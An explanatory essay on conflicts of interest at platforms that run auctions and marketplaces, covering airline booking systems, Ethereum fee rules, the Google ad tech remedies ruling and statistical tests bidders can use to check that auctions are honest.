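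The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, banned the practice in 1984, but the airlines kept their systems. An airline-owned system could no longer use a carrier's identity to rank flights, had to charge all airlines the same booking fees, and had to sell its booking data to all of them if it gave the data to its owner.

The rule on display order was fairly easy to check, since anyone could compare the flights on a screen. Equal booking fees helped rivals less, because the fees American paid to Sabre stayed within its own group, while a rival's fees were a real expense. Rivals also complained for years that agents could book the owner's flights more quickly and reliably than theirs, which a list of flights would not show.

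The airlines later sold their systems. American's parent company spun off the last of Sabre in 2000, and by the end of 2003 the large US carriers had given up their stakes in the other systems. Ownership was probably worth less to the airlines once they could no longer favour their own flights, since an outside owner could collect the same booking fees. The Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, let them lapse in 2004 because the conflict they addressed no longer existed.

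In January 2011 Sabre, which American no longer owned, moved American's flights down its lists. American had been urging travel agencies to connect directly to its own computers, which would have cost Sabre its fees. American sued, obtained a temporary order, and settled with Sabre in 2012. The sale of Sabre had ended Sabre's reason to favour American, but Sabre still controlled the order of the flights and now had its own reason to punish an airline that tried to bypass it. The rule against biased lists, which might have covered an independent Sabre too, had ended more than six years before Sabre moved the flights.

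### Blockchains: burning the operator's share

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. One computer at a time adds a batch of new transactions, called a block. Space in a block is limited, so users offer fees to get in. Whoever produces the block controls the space, picks the transactions and collects the fees, and is therefore both operator and supplier. No separate party exists to take over one of these roles, because the system works by letting strangers take turns producing blocks.

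Until August 2021, Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, sold space in its blocks through a first-price auction, so users had to guess how much to offer. A second-price rule would have removed the need to guess, but the block producer could have entered fake transactions to push up the price.

A reform named EIP-1559 instead requires every transaction in a block to pay the same base fee, which a formula sets from how full the last block was. If the base fee is 8, the next fee is 9 after a block as full as the rules allow, 8 after a block at half the maximum size, and 7 after an empty block. The system destroys, or "burns", the base fee, so the producer never gets it. Users can add a tip, which the producer keeps.

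The base fee is burned because paying it to the producer would undo the reform in two ways. Suppose the base fee is 8 and a user will pay no more than 5. The producer could include the transaction at the recorded fee of 8 and privately refund 4. Both would gain, and the official fee would no longer determine what the user pays. The producer could also fill its block with its own transactions, paying the base fee to itself, to raise the fee for later blocks. When the fee is burned, the producer would have to fund the refund itself, and each fake transaction would cost it 8.

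Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) analysed the reform before it took effect, including the option of paying the base fee to the producer. A shorter version, *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021), compares the reform with a "tipless" rule that fixes the tip in advance. Roughgarden asks whether a producer who considers only the current block can gain by breaking the rules, whether users have a simple best bid, and whether a producer and its users can do better through a private deal.

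| Rule for fees | Safe from a short-sighted producer | Users have a simple best bid | Safe from private deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| EIP-1559 | Yes | Except when demand spikes | Yes |
| Tipless rule | Yes | Yes | Except when demand spikes |

The exceptions arise when the base fee lags behind demand and more users want a place in the block than will fit. Under EIP-1559 they compete on tips, which brings back the first-price auction, whereas under the tipless rule they cannot offer a bigger tip, so those who most want a place have a reason to pay the producer privately.

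EIP-1559 in effect removes the producer's stake in the base fee without giving the auction to anyone else. The result depends on producers being many and short-sighted. Burning the base fee doesn't stop a producer that controls every block from withholding space, a case Roughgarden also considers. Such a producer could leave blocks empty until the base fee was close to zero, then ration the space and collect the whole price as tips. Each empty block cuts the base fee by an eighth, so 18 in a row would reduce it by more than 90 percent.

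No fee rule controls the order of transactions within a block, either. Suppose someone places an order for a token that trades at 100 and is willing to pay up to 105. A block producer who sees the order can buy first, which pushes the price to 104, and then sell after the customer has bought at the higher price. In some blocks, this trading is worth far more than the tips.

Most Ethereum block producers now have specialists assemble their blocks. In this arrangement, called proposer-builder separation, competing "builders" assemble complete blocks and bid to have them used. The "proposer", whose turn it is to add a block, takes the highest bid without seeing the block's contents. The arrangement was meant mainly to let small proposers earn as much as large ones, so that the large ones would not take over, and less to protect users.

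The separation moved the conflict of interest to the builder, which now decides the order of transactions and may trade on its own account. A proposer that saw a block before committing to it could copy the profitable trades, and a builder that was paid first could deliver a worthless block. Most proposers and builders therefore used a "relay", a new party they had to trust to check the block and keep it hidden until the proposer had signed. Some companies ran both a relay and a builder, which created another conflict of interest because they checked blocks in a market where they also competed.

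In April 2023 a proposer tricked a relay into revealing a block early and took about $25 million from trading firms, according to American prosecutors. A further change to Ethereum's rules, EIP-7732, moves the exchange between builder and proposer into the system itself, so they no longer have to rely on a relay. It does not stop the builder from trading ahead of users. By 2024 two or three builders were assembling most of Ethereum's blocks.

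### Ban the selling, or only the favouritism?

The policy dispute over retail sites and other platforms is whether to ban them from selling on their own marketplaces or only from favouring their own products. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) makes the best-known case for the stronger ban. Khan later chaired the FTC when it sued Amazon.

The argument draws on American railroads, banks, television networks and telephone companies. Lawmakers and regulators kept railroads out of the coal business, for example, because a railroad that shipped its own coal had a reason to give other mines worse service. They did not wait for proof that a particular railroad had done so. Khan thinks that when other businesses cannot avoid an intermediary, its incentive and ability to treat them unfairly are threat enough.

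Khan also argues that separation is easier to enforce. When the Federal Communications Commission restricted telephone companies' computing businesses in the early 1970s, it said it could not watch for every subtle favour, and that even the victims might not notice. The Justice Department similarly argued for breaking up AT&T, whose local networks every long-distance rival had to use, because a ban on discrimination would not be enough while AT&T still gained by discriminating. AT&T gave up its local companies under the settlement.

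Even then, the settlement required the newly independent local companies to treat all long-distance carriers equally, and a judge supervised it for 12 years. Khan finds that most historical separations came with similar equal-access rules. Sabre's treatment of American in 2011 suggests why such rules are needed. Separation is simpler to enforce than a conduct rule, but regulators have rarely been able to rely on it alone.

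Khan doubts that moving a platform's own products into a separate division would be enough, because someone would have to police the flow of information between the divisions, and the antitrust agencies have a poor record of doing that. Events between Order 888 and Order 2000 support this view.

Khan concedes that separation has drawbacks. A platform that makes its own goods adds one profit margin, whereas a merchant and a platform would each add their own, so a ban could raise some prices. It could also make a platform less willing to invest. Separation also requires deciding where the platform ends, a problem the courts faced when Microsoft argued that its web browser was part of Windows. Khan would review any separation every two or three years.

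Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) make the leading argument against a ban in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* In their model, a platform can host merchants, sell its own goods or do both, and a ban makes it choose one. They find that the ban can hurt consumers even if the platform copies merchants' products and steers shoppers to its own. In the cases they consider most realistic, it works better to ban the copying and steering but let the platform keep selling.

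The earlier kettle example shows how this can happen. The site sells its own kettle for 36, and a merchant sells one for 40. Suppose the merchant would charge 44 if the house kettle disappeared. Under a ban on selling, buyers who preferred the house kettle would pay 8 more, and those who preferred the merchant's would pay 4 more. A ban on favouritism would let the merchant compete for a fair place in the ranking, while competition from the house kettle would still hold down the merchant's price. The site earns 10 on its own kettle and only 6 in commission on the merchant's, so it might also respond to a ban on selling by closing the marketplace and remaining a shop, and the merchant would lose the customers the ban was meant to help it win.

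Other models differ on how often a platform's own goods do harm. Etro (2023) surveys the theory in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* and concludes that a marketplace rarely has both the motive and the means to harm consumers this way. In a separate paper, Etro discloses consulting work for Amazon and finds that the effect on consumers can depend on whether shoppers are more sensitive to the price of the platform's goods or of merchants' goods. If they are less sensitive to the price of the platform's goods, a platform that sells sets a lower commission and consumers gain, and the reverse happens if they are more sensitive to it.

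Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, in *Online trade platforms*, give more weight to the harmful case. A platform that sells its own goods can raise its commission to make merchants' goods more expensive, which pushes shoppers towards its own goods without changing the ranking. A rule against biased rankings wouldn't prevent this. In *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026), where two platforms compete, each adds its own goods mainly to attract buyers rather than to push merchants out.

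Khan disagrees with Hagiu and colleagues more about enforcement than about economics. Banning an operator from favouring its own products is better than banning it from selling them if the ban works, but Khan's main point is that it often won't. Researchers who have analysed hundreds of thousands of search results still disagree about whether Amazon favours its own products, so a regulator could hardly be sure that the company had stopped. Conduct rules can also make self-preferencing worse. *Gatekeepers and Self Preferencing* (Decarolis and Li, 2026) starts from evidence that remedies have sometimes done so. Its main example is a French case against Google's advertising business.

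The choice also depends on what buyers would lose. In simulations by Farronato and colleagues, shoppers lost far more when Amazon's brands disappeared than when they only moved down the page. That favours leaving a retail site's own products on sale. A town loses little when its utility stops running the power line, because the utility's power plant is still there. An ad exchange looks more like the power line than the retail site, since publishers would still have the same slots to sell if someone else ran the auction. However, an American judge has declined to make Google sell its exchange.

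## Why did a US court leave Google's ad exchange whole, and what did it order instead?

Judge Brinkema heard eleven days of evidence in September and October 2025 on how to end the two monopolies she had found. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell AdX, its ad exchange, and publish part of the code of DFP, its ad server for publishers. Google asked to keep both and offered to run them differently. On September 2, 2026, she let Google keep both and imposed rules on its conduct.

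### The case for a sale

The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would give Google about a year to sign a contract to sell AdX to a buyer the plaintiffs approved, and bar it from running another such exchange for ten years. Google would also have to publish DFP's "final auction logic", the code that decides which ad wins a slot and at what price, and a neutral body would administer the published version. If competition still did not return, Google might have to sell the rest of DFP too.

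The final auction logic matters because publishers sell some slots in advance, and DFP has to compare those direct deals with live bids. Suppose a publisher has promised an advertiser 100,000 showings this month, and an exchange bids 5 for the next slot. If there is plenty of time left to deliver the showings, the publisher should take the 5. DFP makes this choice by assigning the direct deal an internal price. The exchange wins if that price is 4.90 but loses if it is 5.10. The publisher sees who won but not the internal price, so it can't tell whether DFP set that price to favor AdX.

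A rule could forbid Google from favoring AdX in this choice, but Google would still gain by doing so, since it earns the exchange fee only on sales through AdX. Under an order to treat all exchanges alike, Google would therefore have to act against its own interest many millions of times a day. If someone else owned AdX, Google would not earn that fee and would lose this reason to favor AdX.

The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) lists seven ways Google could get round such an order. For example, Google could delay bids that pass through rivals' software, send rivals less data about the reader, charge more for using a rival's route, or have AdX answer fewer requests from other ad servers. Andres Lerner, Google's economist, discussed 15 methods in his testimony and accepted that there might be more. Many of these methods would have an innocent explanation. For instance,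 if AdX doesn't answer a rival ad server's request, the publisher cannot tell whether AdX held back a bid or had no interested buyer.

The government added that fear of such tricks would preserve the monopolies even if Google behaved perfectly. Publishers won't pay to switch ad servers, and rivals won't invest in building them, if they expect Google to find a new advantage. Grant Whitmore, the publishing executive, worried that Google would follow the letter of an order but not its spirit. All but one of the outside industry witnesses said competition would not return while Google kept both products. But some had a stake in the outcome. The heads of PubMatic and Index Exchange, which run rival exchanges, testified in favour of a sale, and both companies sued Google that autumn.

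### Google's case against it

Google (2025) argued that a court may break up a company only if the government shows that conduct rules would fail and that there is a "significant causal connection" between the illegal acts and the monopoly. It said AdX was strong largely because of the many small advertisers who buy through Google Ads, and that Google had won those customers through its success in search. This defence was awkward because Judge Mehta had found that Google protected its lead in search illegally. Google argued more convincingly that no court had ever ordered a sale to remedy the tying of one product to another. The government answered that Google had acquired these two monopolies illegally, whereas in the search case, and in the Microsoft case two decades earlier, the courts found only that the company had illegally protected a monopoly it already had.

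The government's economist, Robin Lee, agreed under questioning from the judge that well-designed and well-enforced conduct rules would make a sale unnecessary. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether Google would obey such rules and whether anyone could detect a violation. Google said that courts normally presume a defendant will obey, that French regulators had reported no breach of its earlier ad tech settlement, and that private lawsuits seeking billions gave it good reason to comply. The Justice Department replied that the same regulators had fined Google €250 million in 2024 for breaking commitments in a different case. It also calculated that all of Google's EU antitrust fines, more than €8 billion, equaled about one month of its parent company's profit.

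Google also warned of disruption, saying the government's timetable would shut down the old versions of AdX and DFP up to 21 months before every customer had moved. Its systems handle about 55 million bid requests a second. The government countered that Google's own staff had studied these changes before the first trial and found them feasible. On the stand, those employees played down their conclusions, and one called the study a brainstorming document. But the timetable looks optimistic. The government wanted the auction code published within 12 months, while a software expert at the trial estimated 24, according to PPC Land (2026).

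A sale also would not guarantee that Google's advertisers kept buying through AdX. Google warned that publishers might lose access to those advertisers. This could happen because Google Ads would no longer earn an exchange fee on other companies' websites, and so would steer more of its customers' money to Google's own pages.

Google pointed out that exchanges can lose business quickly without a break-up. The share of DFP's US ad impressions won through header bidding rose from 25 percent in 2019 to 58 percent in 2025. Google ended Last Look in 2019, so the figures are consistent with a change in conduct shifting business to rivals, though they don't prove that ending Last Look caused the increase.

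### Why the judge refused

Judge Brinkema concluded that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She thought that sharing data with rivals and connecting Google's products to theirs would achieve the same result, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026). She agreed with Google that courts do not order sales in tying cases, and held that a break-up is not meant to provide "certainty" that a company has no motive to break the law again. But she rejected Google's claim that ending a monopoly is not a proper aim of a remedy, as the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) notes.

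Her order would not make Google's auctions credible in Akbarpour and Li's sense, because Google could still gain from cheating. It relies on supervision and the threat of punishment to outweigh that gain, which can work only if someone is likely to notice a breach.

She found a sale unrealistic partly because no buyer had committed. Interested companies had testified that they couldn't commit before inspecting the business, which, as Montoya points out, is normal in any acquisition. During the trial, Digiday reported, she had also said that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. She also wrote in her opinion that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of open-web display advertising. A fast-changing market is a reason to doubt both a sale that takes years and a detailed list of forbidden conduct, which can also go out of date.

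Her argument about delay is more persuasive. At closing arguments, she said that conduct rules could take effect during an appeal but a sale probably could not, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*. Publishers might have waited years for a sale, only for an appeals court to overturn the order, as one did with the Microsoft break-up in 2001.

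### What she ordered

To break the illegal tie, AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers, so a publisher can leave DFP without losing Google's advertisers.

AdX and DFP must also connect to Prebid, free software that many publishers use for header bidding. If a publisher uses Prebid to collect the bids, AdX must bid without the Last Look it once had, and Prebid selects the winner by rules that anyone can read. DFP still chooses between that winner and the publisher's direct deals. Google does not have to publish the code DFP uses to make that choice, though it has agreed to disclose more about how its auctions work.

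Google Ads may no longer favour AdX or DFP when it places bids. It also may not connect directly to DFP, which could have recreated the old tie without AdX. Montoya describes an exception for bids that serve an advertiser's requested return on spending. Advertisers would want that exception, but Google Ads itself predicts the return. Suppose an advertiser will pay 1 for a click. If Google Ads predicts 2 clicks per hundred showings for a slot on AdX and 1.8 for a similar slot on a rival exchange, it will bid 10 percent less on the rival. The lower prediction may be accurate, for instance because the rival carries more fraudulent traffic. Checking this would require comparing the predictions with the clicks that followed.

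The rules last six years, as Google proposed, instead of the 15 the government wanted. They cover open-web display ads but not mobile apps, social media, most video or DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. Judge Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation by Google, which matters because the publishers and exchanges best placed to report a breach depend on Google for income.

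Her opinion explains these rules, but only a final judgment binds Google. On October 2 the two sides filed a joint draft of that judgment with their disagreements in brackets. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reports that Google's wording would let it wait up to 24 months after the judgment to open AdX to publishers outside the United States, or longer where local law interferes. In the opinion, the judge expects Google to carry out the remedies within 15 months. Google also left out the government's whole section on enforcement, calling it unnecessary.

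Both sides accept a clause that lets Google operate its own copy of Prebid. A publisher that used Google's copy would again depend on Google to run the auction honestly.

Judge Brinkema had not signed a judgment by October 6. Google has said since April 2025 that it will appeal the finding that it broke the law. The Justice Department has not ruled out appealing the judge's refusal to order a sale of the exchange, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

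### Who watches Google

The court will appoint a monitor and a technical committee to check that Google complies. Google has offered to give the monitor source code, data and access to its employees. With these, the monitor can check what publishers can't see, such as whether AdX responds to a rival ad server as often and as fast as to Google's own, DFP. The two sides still disagree about how much authority the monitor should have.

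American courts have tried this before. The 2002 judgment against Microsoft set up a three-person technical committee with access to the company's source code. Most of the judgment was due to expire after five years, but parts of it ran until 2011, largely because Microsoft took so long to produce usable technical documents for its competitors. Jay Himes, Jason Nieh and Ron Schnell, who were involved in monitoring such orders, later wrote that oversight of Microsoft was "much longer and rockier" than either side had expected. The Justice Department quoted them at closing arguments in the Google case, in which Nieh was Google's technical expert. They also wrote that a company's natural incentive is to do the least it can defend as compliance.

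Judge Mehta's opinion in the search case, for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives a reason to doubt checks made after the event. He had ordered Google to share data with competitors, and the plaintiffs suggested auditing any competitor suspected of misusing it. He chose yearly recertification instead because, he wrote, the misuse would probably have happened before anyone had grounds for an audit. Similarly, a monitor who discovers in the third year that AdX has been slow to answer rivals can stop the delays, but some of those rivals may have given up by then.

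### Europe wants the conflict itself removed

The European Commission examined much of the same conduct and demanded more than Judge Brinkema, whose order requires Google to act as if it had no conflict of interest. On September 5, 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and ordered it to stop favouring its own services and to end the "inherent conflicts of interest" in its ad business. Its preliminary view was that only a sale of part of the business would end those conflicts. The decision also covers Project Poirot, in which DV360 cut its bids on rival exchanges.

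Google refused to sell anything. In November 2025 it offered changes much like those Judge Brinkema later ordered, and in January 2026 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. By early September 2026 the Commission had not settled on a remedy, though Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, had signalled that a sale seemed necessary, PPC Land reported. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer who has litigated against Google, expected the American ruling to make the Commission more hesitant.

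The Commission doubts that conduct rules would work because it believes Google has repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. Judge Brinkema heard similar evidence and gave it less weight. A Swedish judgment supports the Commission's caution. In July 2026, a Stockholm court ordered Google to pay damages to Klarna, which owns a price-comparison service. The court found that the changes Google made in 2017 to comply with the comparison-shopping decision had never ended the abuse, according to PPC Land. By then, Google had operated under those changes for almost nine years.

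### Disclosure in search advertising

Judge Mehta faced a different problem, because Google owns the ad space on its search pages and no rival exchange needs access to it. His September 2025 ruling requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its search-ad auctions, so that it cannot raise prices by quietly adjusting how they work.

In the earlier example of squashing, advertiser A could learn from disclosure that Google, not rival B, had raised A's price from 3 to 3.60 a click. But A will still pay 3.60 if a click is worth 4 to it and no other company sells that space. Disclosing the random swaps might even raise bids, since an advertiser that learns it must bid more than 9 to be sure of the top slot may do so.

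Much also depends on what counts as a material change. Google prefers small steps, so it might make five 2 percent increases, totaling 10.4 percent, and consider each too small to announce. The announcements it does make will probably help regulators more than advertisers, because an economist who knows the date of a change can compare prices before and after it.

Judge Mehta did not make Google restore the option of bidding only on exact searches. He also declined to make it share its advertising data, because the plaintiffs had not shown how that would increase competition.

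### Which breaches the orders would stop

| Practice | What now applies | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| AdX sends live bids only through DFP | Access for rival ad servers and Prebid | Prevents a refusal; a slow or partial answer would take a monitor to find |
| First Look and Last Look | A ban, and the option of an auction in Prebid | Prevents them, most reliably where Google does not run the auction |
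| One price floor for every exchange | A ban | Prevents it, because publishers would notice its return |
| Google Ads bids less on rival exchanges | Equal treatment, with an exception for advertisers' returns | Prevents open favouritism; biased predictions would take a monitor to find |
| DV360 bids less on rival exchanges | Only the European decision | The American order misses it |
| Google Ads keeps hidden margins | Nothing, if it treats all exchanges alike | Both sets of American rules miss it |
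| Squashing, format pricing and random swaps | Disclosure of material changes | Reveals the larger changes and prevents none |

The hidden margins are left over from Project Bernanke. Suppose an advertiser pays Google Ads 6 for the clicks an ad brings in, and Google Ads bids only 4 for the slot on AdX and every rival exchange. Google obeys the rule because it treats the exchanges equally. It can put the remaining 2 towards slots its customers would otherwise lose, as it did under Bernanke, provided it does not favour AdX in doing so.

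None of the American orders sets AdX's fee either, although Judge Brinkema had found that its usual 20 percent was higher than a competitive market would allow. Google executive Tim Craycroft would not commit to lowering it in his testimony. Lerner told the court, based on calculations by one of the government's experts, that ending the single price floor would by itself bring the fee down to 16.6 percent or less. Google dropped the single floor in December 2025, so publishers can check that prediction against their own accounts without waiting for the monitor.

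## What can an auditor detect?

The court-appointed monitor for Google will have access to source code and internal data. An advertiser has only its own bids, which of them won, and the bills. Studies of Amazon's spot prices and search rankings had to rely on publicly visible data, but a bidder can also run experiments.

### One bidder and its own bills

In 2018 the advertising company AdRoll checked four exchanges that had told it they were running second-price auctions. *Questioning Second-Price Auctions in Ad Tech* (Wilson, 2018) compares what AdRoll paid with what it bid. On one exchange, AdRoll regularly won for a small fraction of its bid, as expected in a second-price auction. On another, it usually paid exactly what it bid. On a third, it often paid either its full bid or about 90 percent of it, and a real rival could hardly keep bidding 90 percent of a bid it could not see. On the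 fourth, prices did not cluster oddly, but AdRoll almost never won cheaply.

Wilson allows for harmless explanations, such as header bidding or a misunderstanding about which auctions were second-price. AdRoll could protect itself without knowing the cause. It trained software to predict the likelihood of paying close to its full bid, and bid less when that likelihood was high. In controlled trials, this served its customers significantly better than trusting the exchanges' labels.

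A bidder can learn more by deliberately varying its bids. In an honest second-price auction, its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so a price that rises with its bid suggests that the auction isn't honest. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie, Munoz Medina and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to build tests for ad buyers. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (Deng and colleagues, 2020) turns it into a score of 1 for a strategyproof auction and 0 for a first-price auction.

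To estimate the score, a bidder with value v splits similar auctions into groups at random. It bids slightly more than v in one group and slightly less in another. For each group it works out a surplus as if its bid were its true value, which is the bid times the number of items won, minus total payments. The score is

(surplus at (1 + α)v − surplus at (1 − α)v) / (2α × v × items won when bidding v)

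where α is the size of the change. The groups must be of equal size, and in the exact definition α shrinks towards zero. The formula works because a bidder whose value rises slightly in a strategyproof auction gains that much on each item it was already winning, and its prices stay the same.

Suppose a bidder values each item at 10 and its one rival is equally likely to bid anything between 0 and 20. The bidder bids 11 in 1,000 auctions and 9 in another 1,000. In an honest second-price auction, the bid of 11 wins 550 items at an average price of 5.50, and the bid of 9 wins 450 at an average of 4.50. If surplus is measured as bid minus price, the totals are 3,025 and 2,025, a difference of 1,000. A bid of 10 would win 500 items worth 5,000. The two test bids differ by a fifth of the bidder's value, and a fifth of 5,000 is also 1,000, so the score is 1.

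| What the winner pays | Surplus when bidding 11 | Surplus when bidding 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's bid | 3,025 | 2,025 | 1 |
| Halfway between the two bids | 1,512.50 | 1,012.50 | 0.5 |
| Its own bid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 340 auctions at each bid, chance typically moves an honest auction's score by about 0.25, so a score of 0.5 would be suspicious. An operator that takes only a tenth of the gap between the bids scores 0.9, and detecting that with the same confidence requires 25 times as many auctions. If the auction is honest, running the experiment by bidding 11 or 9 instead of 10 costs the bidder only 1 percent of its gains.

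*Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) measures something closer to a bidder's interests, namely how much more it could earn by not bidding its true value. In the same example, the best false bid in a first-price auction is 5, which earns 1.25 more per auction than bidding 10. If the operator runs a second-price auction but secretly sets the reserve at half the highest bid, the best false bid is 8 and earns only 0.125 more. The method tries many bids, then concentrates on the most profitable ones, while always bidding the true value in one group for comparison.

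None of these tests shows whether a price is too high. If the operator sets a hidden reserve of 7 before it sees any bids, the average price of an item won with a bid of 10 rises from 5 to 7.45, but the score stays at 1. A phantom bid of 7 has the same effect if the operator chooses it without looking at the real bids.

### When today's bids set tomorrow's reserve

An operator that uses bids from past auctions to set reserve prices in later ones can pass any test that examines each auction separately. To detect this, an advertiser has to raise its bids on some ad slots and lower them on others for a while, then bid the same amount on both groups and check whether the prices differ.

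*Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (Deng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2021) extends the score to this case. Suppose an exchange has one buyer, whose value for each slot is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. The exchange sets no reserve in the first period, then in the second sets the reserve that would have earned the most from the first period's bids. If the buyer bids honestly in the first period, it faces a reserve of 10 in the second and gains 2.50 per slot on average. If it bids 10 percent less, the reserve is 9 and it gains 3.03. The extended score is 1 minus the revenue from the reserve divided by the slots' value to the buyer, which here is 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. The same formula holds whenever the reserve moves in proportion to earlier bids.

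The experiment can fail if it adds a fixed amount to every bid, because Lahaie and colleagues show that this can lower the best reserve. For example, if a buyer bids 2 on four slots in five and 12 on the fifth, the best reserve is 12, which earns an average of 2.40 per slot, while a reserve of 2 earns 2. If the buyer adds 1 to every bid, the best reserve falls to 3, which sells every slot and earns 3 per slot, while a reserve of 13 earns only 2.60. Raising every bid by the same percentage avoids this problem.

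A randomized test can also fail to detect that an exchange is using a buyer's bids to set its reserve prices. Suppose the exchange sets one reserve price per website, and the buyer raises a random half of its bids on every site. The exchange uses both halves to set the reserve and applies the same reserve to both, so the buyer sees no difference between them, however closely the reserve follows its bids. To detect the effect, the buyer has to raise all its bids on some sites and lower them on others, which requires guessing how the exchange groups its ad slots.

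This gives the operator several ways to escape detection. It can group slots by something buyers can't observe, or set each buyer's reserve from the bids of similar buyers so that no single buyer has much influence. It can also wait before using what it has learned, although *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) offers a test that can detect such delays. In *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues warn that other business limits on the reserve also weaken a buyer's tests. But they find that buyers can detect this kind of pricing at a reasonable cost.

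Deng and colleagues also design reserves that earn more for the same effect on the score by choosing at random among several levels. They want to give buyers less reason to underbid, but such reserves would also be harder for buyers to detect. Several of these researchers worked at Google, and two of the three behind the 2019 study of false bids worked at Facebook. Advertisers who want to check an operator are therefore relying largely on tests that operators' employees devised, though that doesn't discredit the methods.

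### Bidders who compare notes

Together, bidders can rule out innocent explanations for a result that none of them could rule out alone. The economists Grigoryan and Möller's auditability index is the minimum number of bidders who must compare bids and results to expose the breach that is hardest to detect. A low index means that bidders can prove a breach while revealing little private information.

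The index is 2 for a first-price auction. The winner can detect an overcharge alone, and if the operator gives the item to a lower bidder, the highest bidder and the winner can prove it by showing each other their bids. The index for a second-price auction is the total number of bidders, because the false bid of 9.99 might seem to have come from anyone missing from the group.

An auditor who has the bids and results of a random half of the bidders in a first-price auction has about a one in four chance of holding both of the records needed to expose a misdirected sale. In a second-price auction, half the records can never prove that the operator invented the second bid. The ad exchanges' move to first-price auctions therefore made outside checks easier.

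An auditor could not detect Last Look from a single sale, even with every bid, because the buyer who saw the rival's bid first did beat it by a cent. But if the same bidder kept winning by a cent over many sales, that would be hard to explain as luck.

An auditor also cannot tell from pooled bids how much the operator had to sell. In the earlier example with bids of 10, 8 and 3, an operator that hides one of its two machines charges the highest bidder 8, which is the price the rule requires when there is only one machine.

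In *Self-Auditable Auctions*, Woodward asks what a seller must disclose afterwards for bidders to believe that it followed its rules. They can believe it if no other result that fits the disclosed facts would have been better for the seller, because the seller then had no reason to lie. When nothing limits what a seller can claim about its supply, the only rules that pass this test without further disclosure are menus, under which what each buyer gets and pays depends only on that buyer's own choice.

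Making winners pay their own bids does not solve the supply problem. Suppose a seller promises to sell two machines, each costing 4 to run, and the bids are 10 and 3. The seller would lose 1 on the second machine, so it would rather sell only one and say that it had no other. Woodward finds that if sellers announce a fixed supply, pay-as-bid auctions are no easier to audit than auctions with one price for all winners.

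The seller could instead announce that, once the bids are in, it will sell whatever quantity earns it the most. A pay-as-bid auction then needs no further disclosure, because the seller wants to do what it announced, which is to accept the bid of 10 and refuse the bid of 3. If all buyers pay the same price, the seller could still misreport the bid that sets it. Even in a pay-as-bid auction, though, the seller earns more on average if disclosure lets it commit to a supply schedule, so an operator may have its own reasons to let someone count its machines.

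### Replaying the auction

An inspector with the operator's logs and software can rerun a past auction with one bid changed and the rest held fixed. If raising the winner's bid from 10 to 11 raises the price from 6 to 6.60, the price depends on the winner's bid. An outside bidder has to take part in thousands of auctions to separate such an effect from chance.

Developers already test their own systems this way. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) took 1,000 logged auctions, multiplied an ad's bid by each of ten factors between 0.2 and 2, and checked whether an ad that qualified for the auction at one bid ever failed to qualify at a higher one. Such failures were so rare that the paper counts them per 100,000 tests.

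An auditor can still miss a breach that occurs only in unusual circumstances. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) considers an auditor who can enter any combination of bids but cannot read the code. With 20 bidders who each bid either high or low, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and finding a breach in one of them can take about that many trials. If the operator would have to change the outcome in at least 1 percent of combinations to make the auction strategyproof, the number of trials is closer to 2,000 (20 divided by 0.01) times a modest factor. A rare breach may still be lucrative, so an auditor might do better to test the most valuable auctions first.

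### The electricity monitor

Few inspectors have as much access as Monitoring Analytics, a separate company that monitors PJM's wholesale electricity market. PJM runs that market and the power grid in all or part of 13 American states and in Washington, D.C. PJM owns no power plants, so the monitor mainly watches the companies that do, and it sees their offers and cost data. PJM's rules, quoted in Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), require the monitor to send its annual report to federal and state regulators at the same time as to PJM's board.

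PJM tests for market power mainly by checking whether buyers could get enough power without a supplier and two of its largest competitors. Suppose a town needs 95 megawatts, and only six suppliers can serve it because the lines are congested. They have 60, 50, 40, 30, 30 and 20 megawatts, or 230 in total.

| Supplier tested | Left without it and the two largest others | Share of demand | Result |
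|---|---|---|---|
| A (60), B (50) or C (40) | 80 | 84% | Fails |
| D (30) or E (30) | 90 | 95% | Fails |
| F (20) | 100 | 105% | Passes |

The town could do without A, or even without both A and B, but not without all three of A, B and C. Three suppliers may be few enough to raise their prices together without any agreement. When a supplier fails the test, PJM can limit its offer to roughly what its plant costs to run. The test measures only whether the supplier could overcharge, so nobody has to show that it planned to.

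PJM also runs capacity auctions, in which owners promise, usually three years ahead, to have plants available. Under the rules reproduced in PJM (2012), the monitor calculates an offer cap for each existing plant from data its owner submits. A cap is needed because an owner can withhold a plant by pricing it too high as well as by not offering it.

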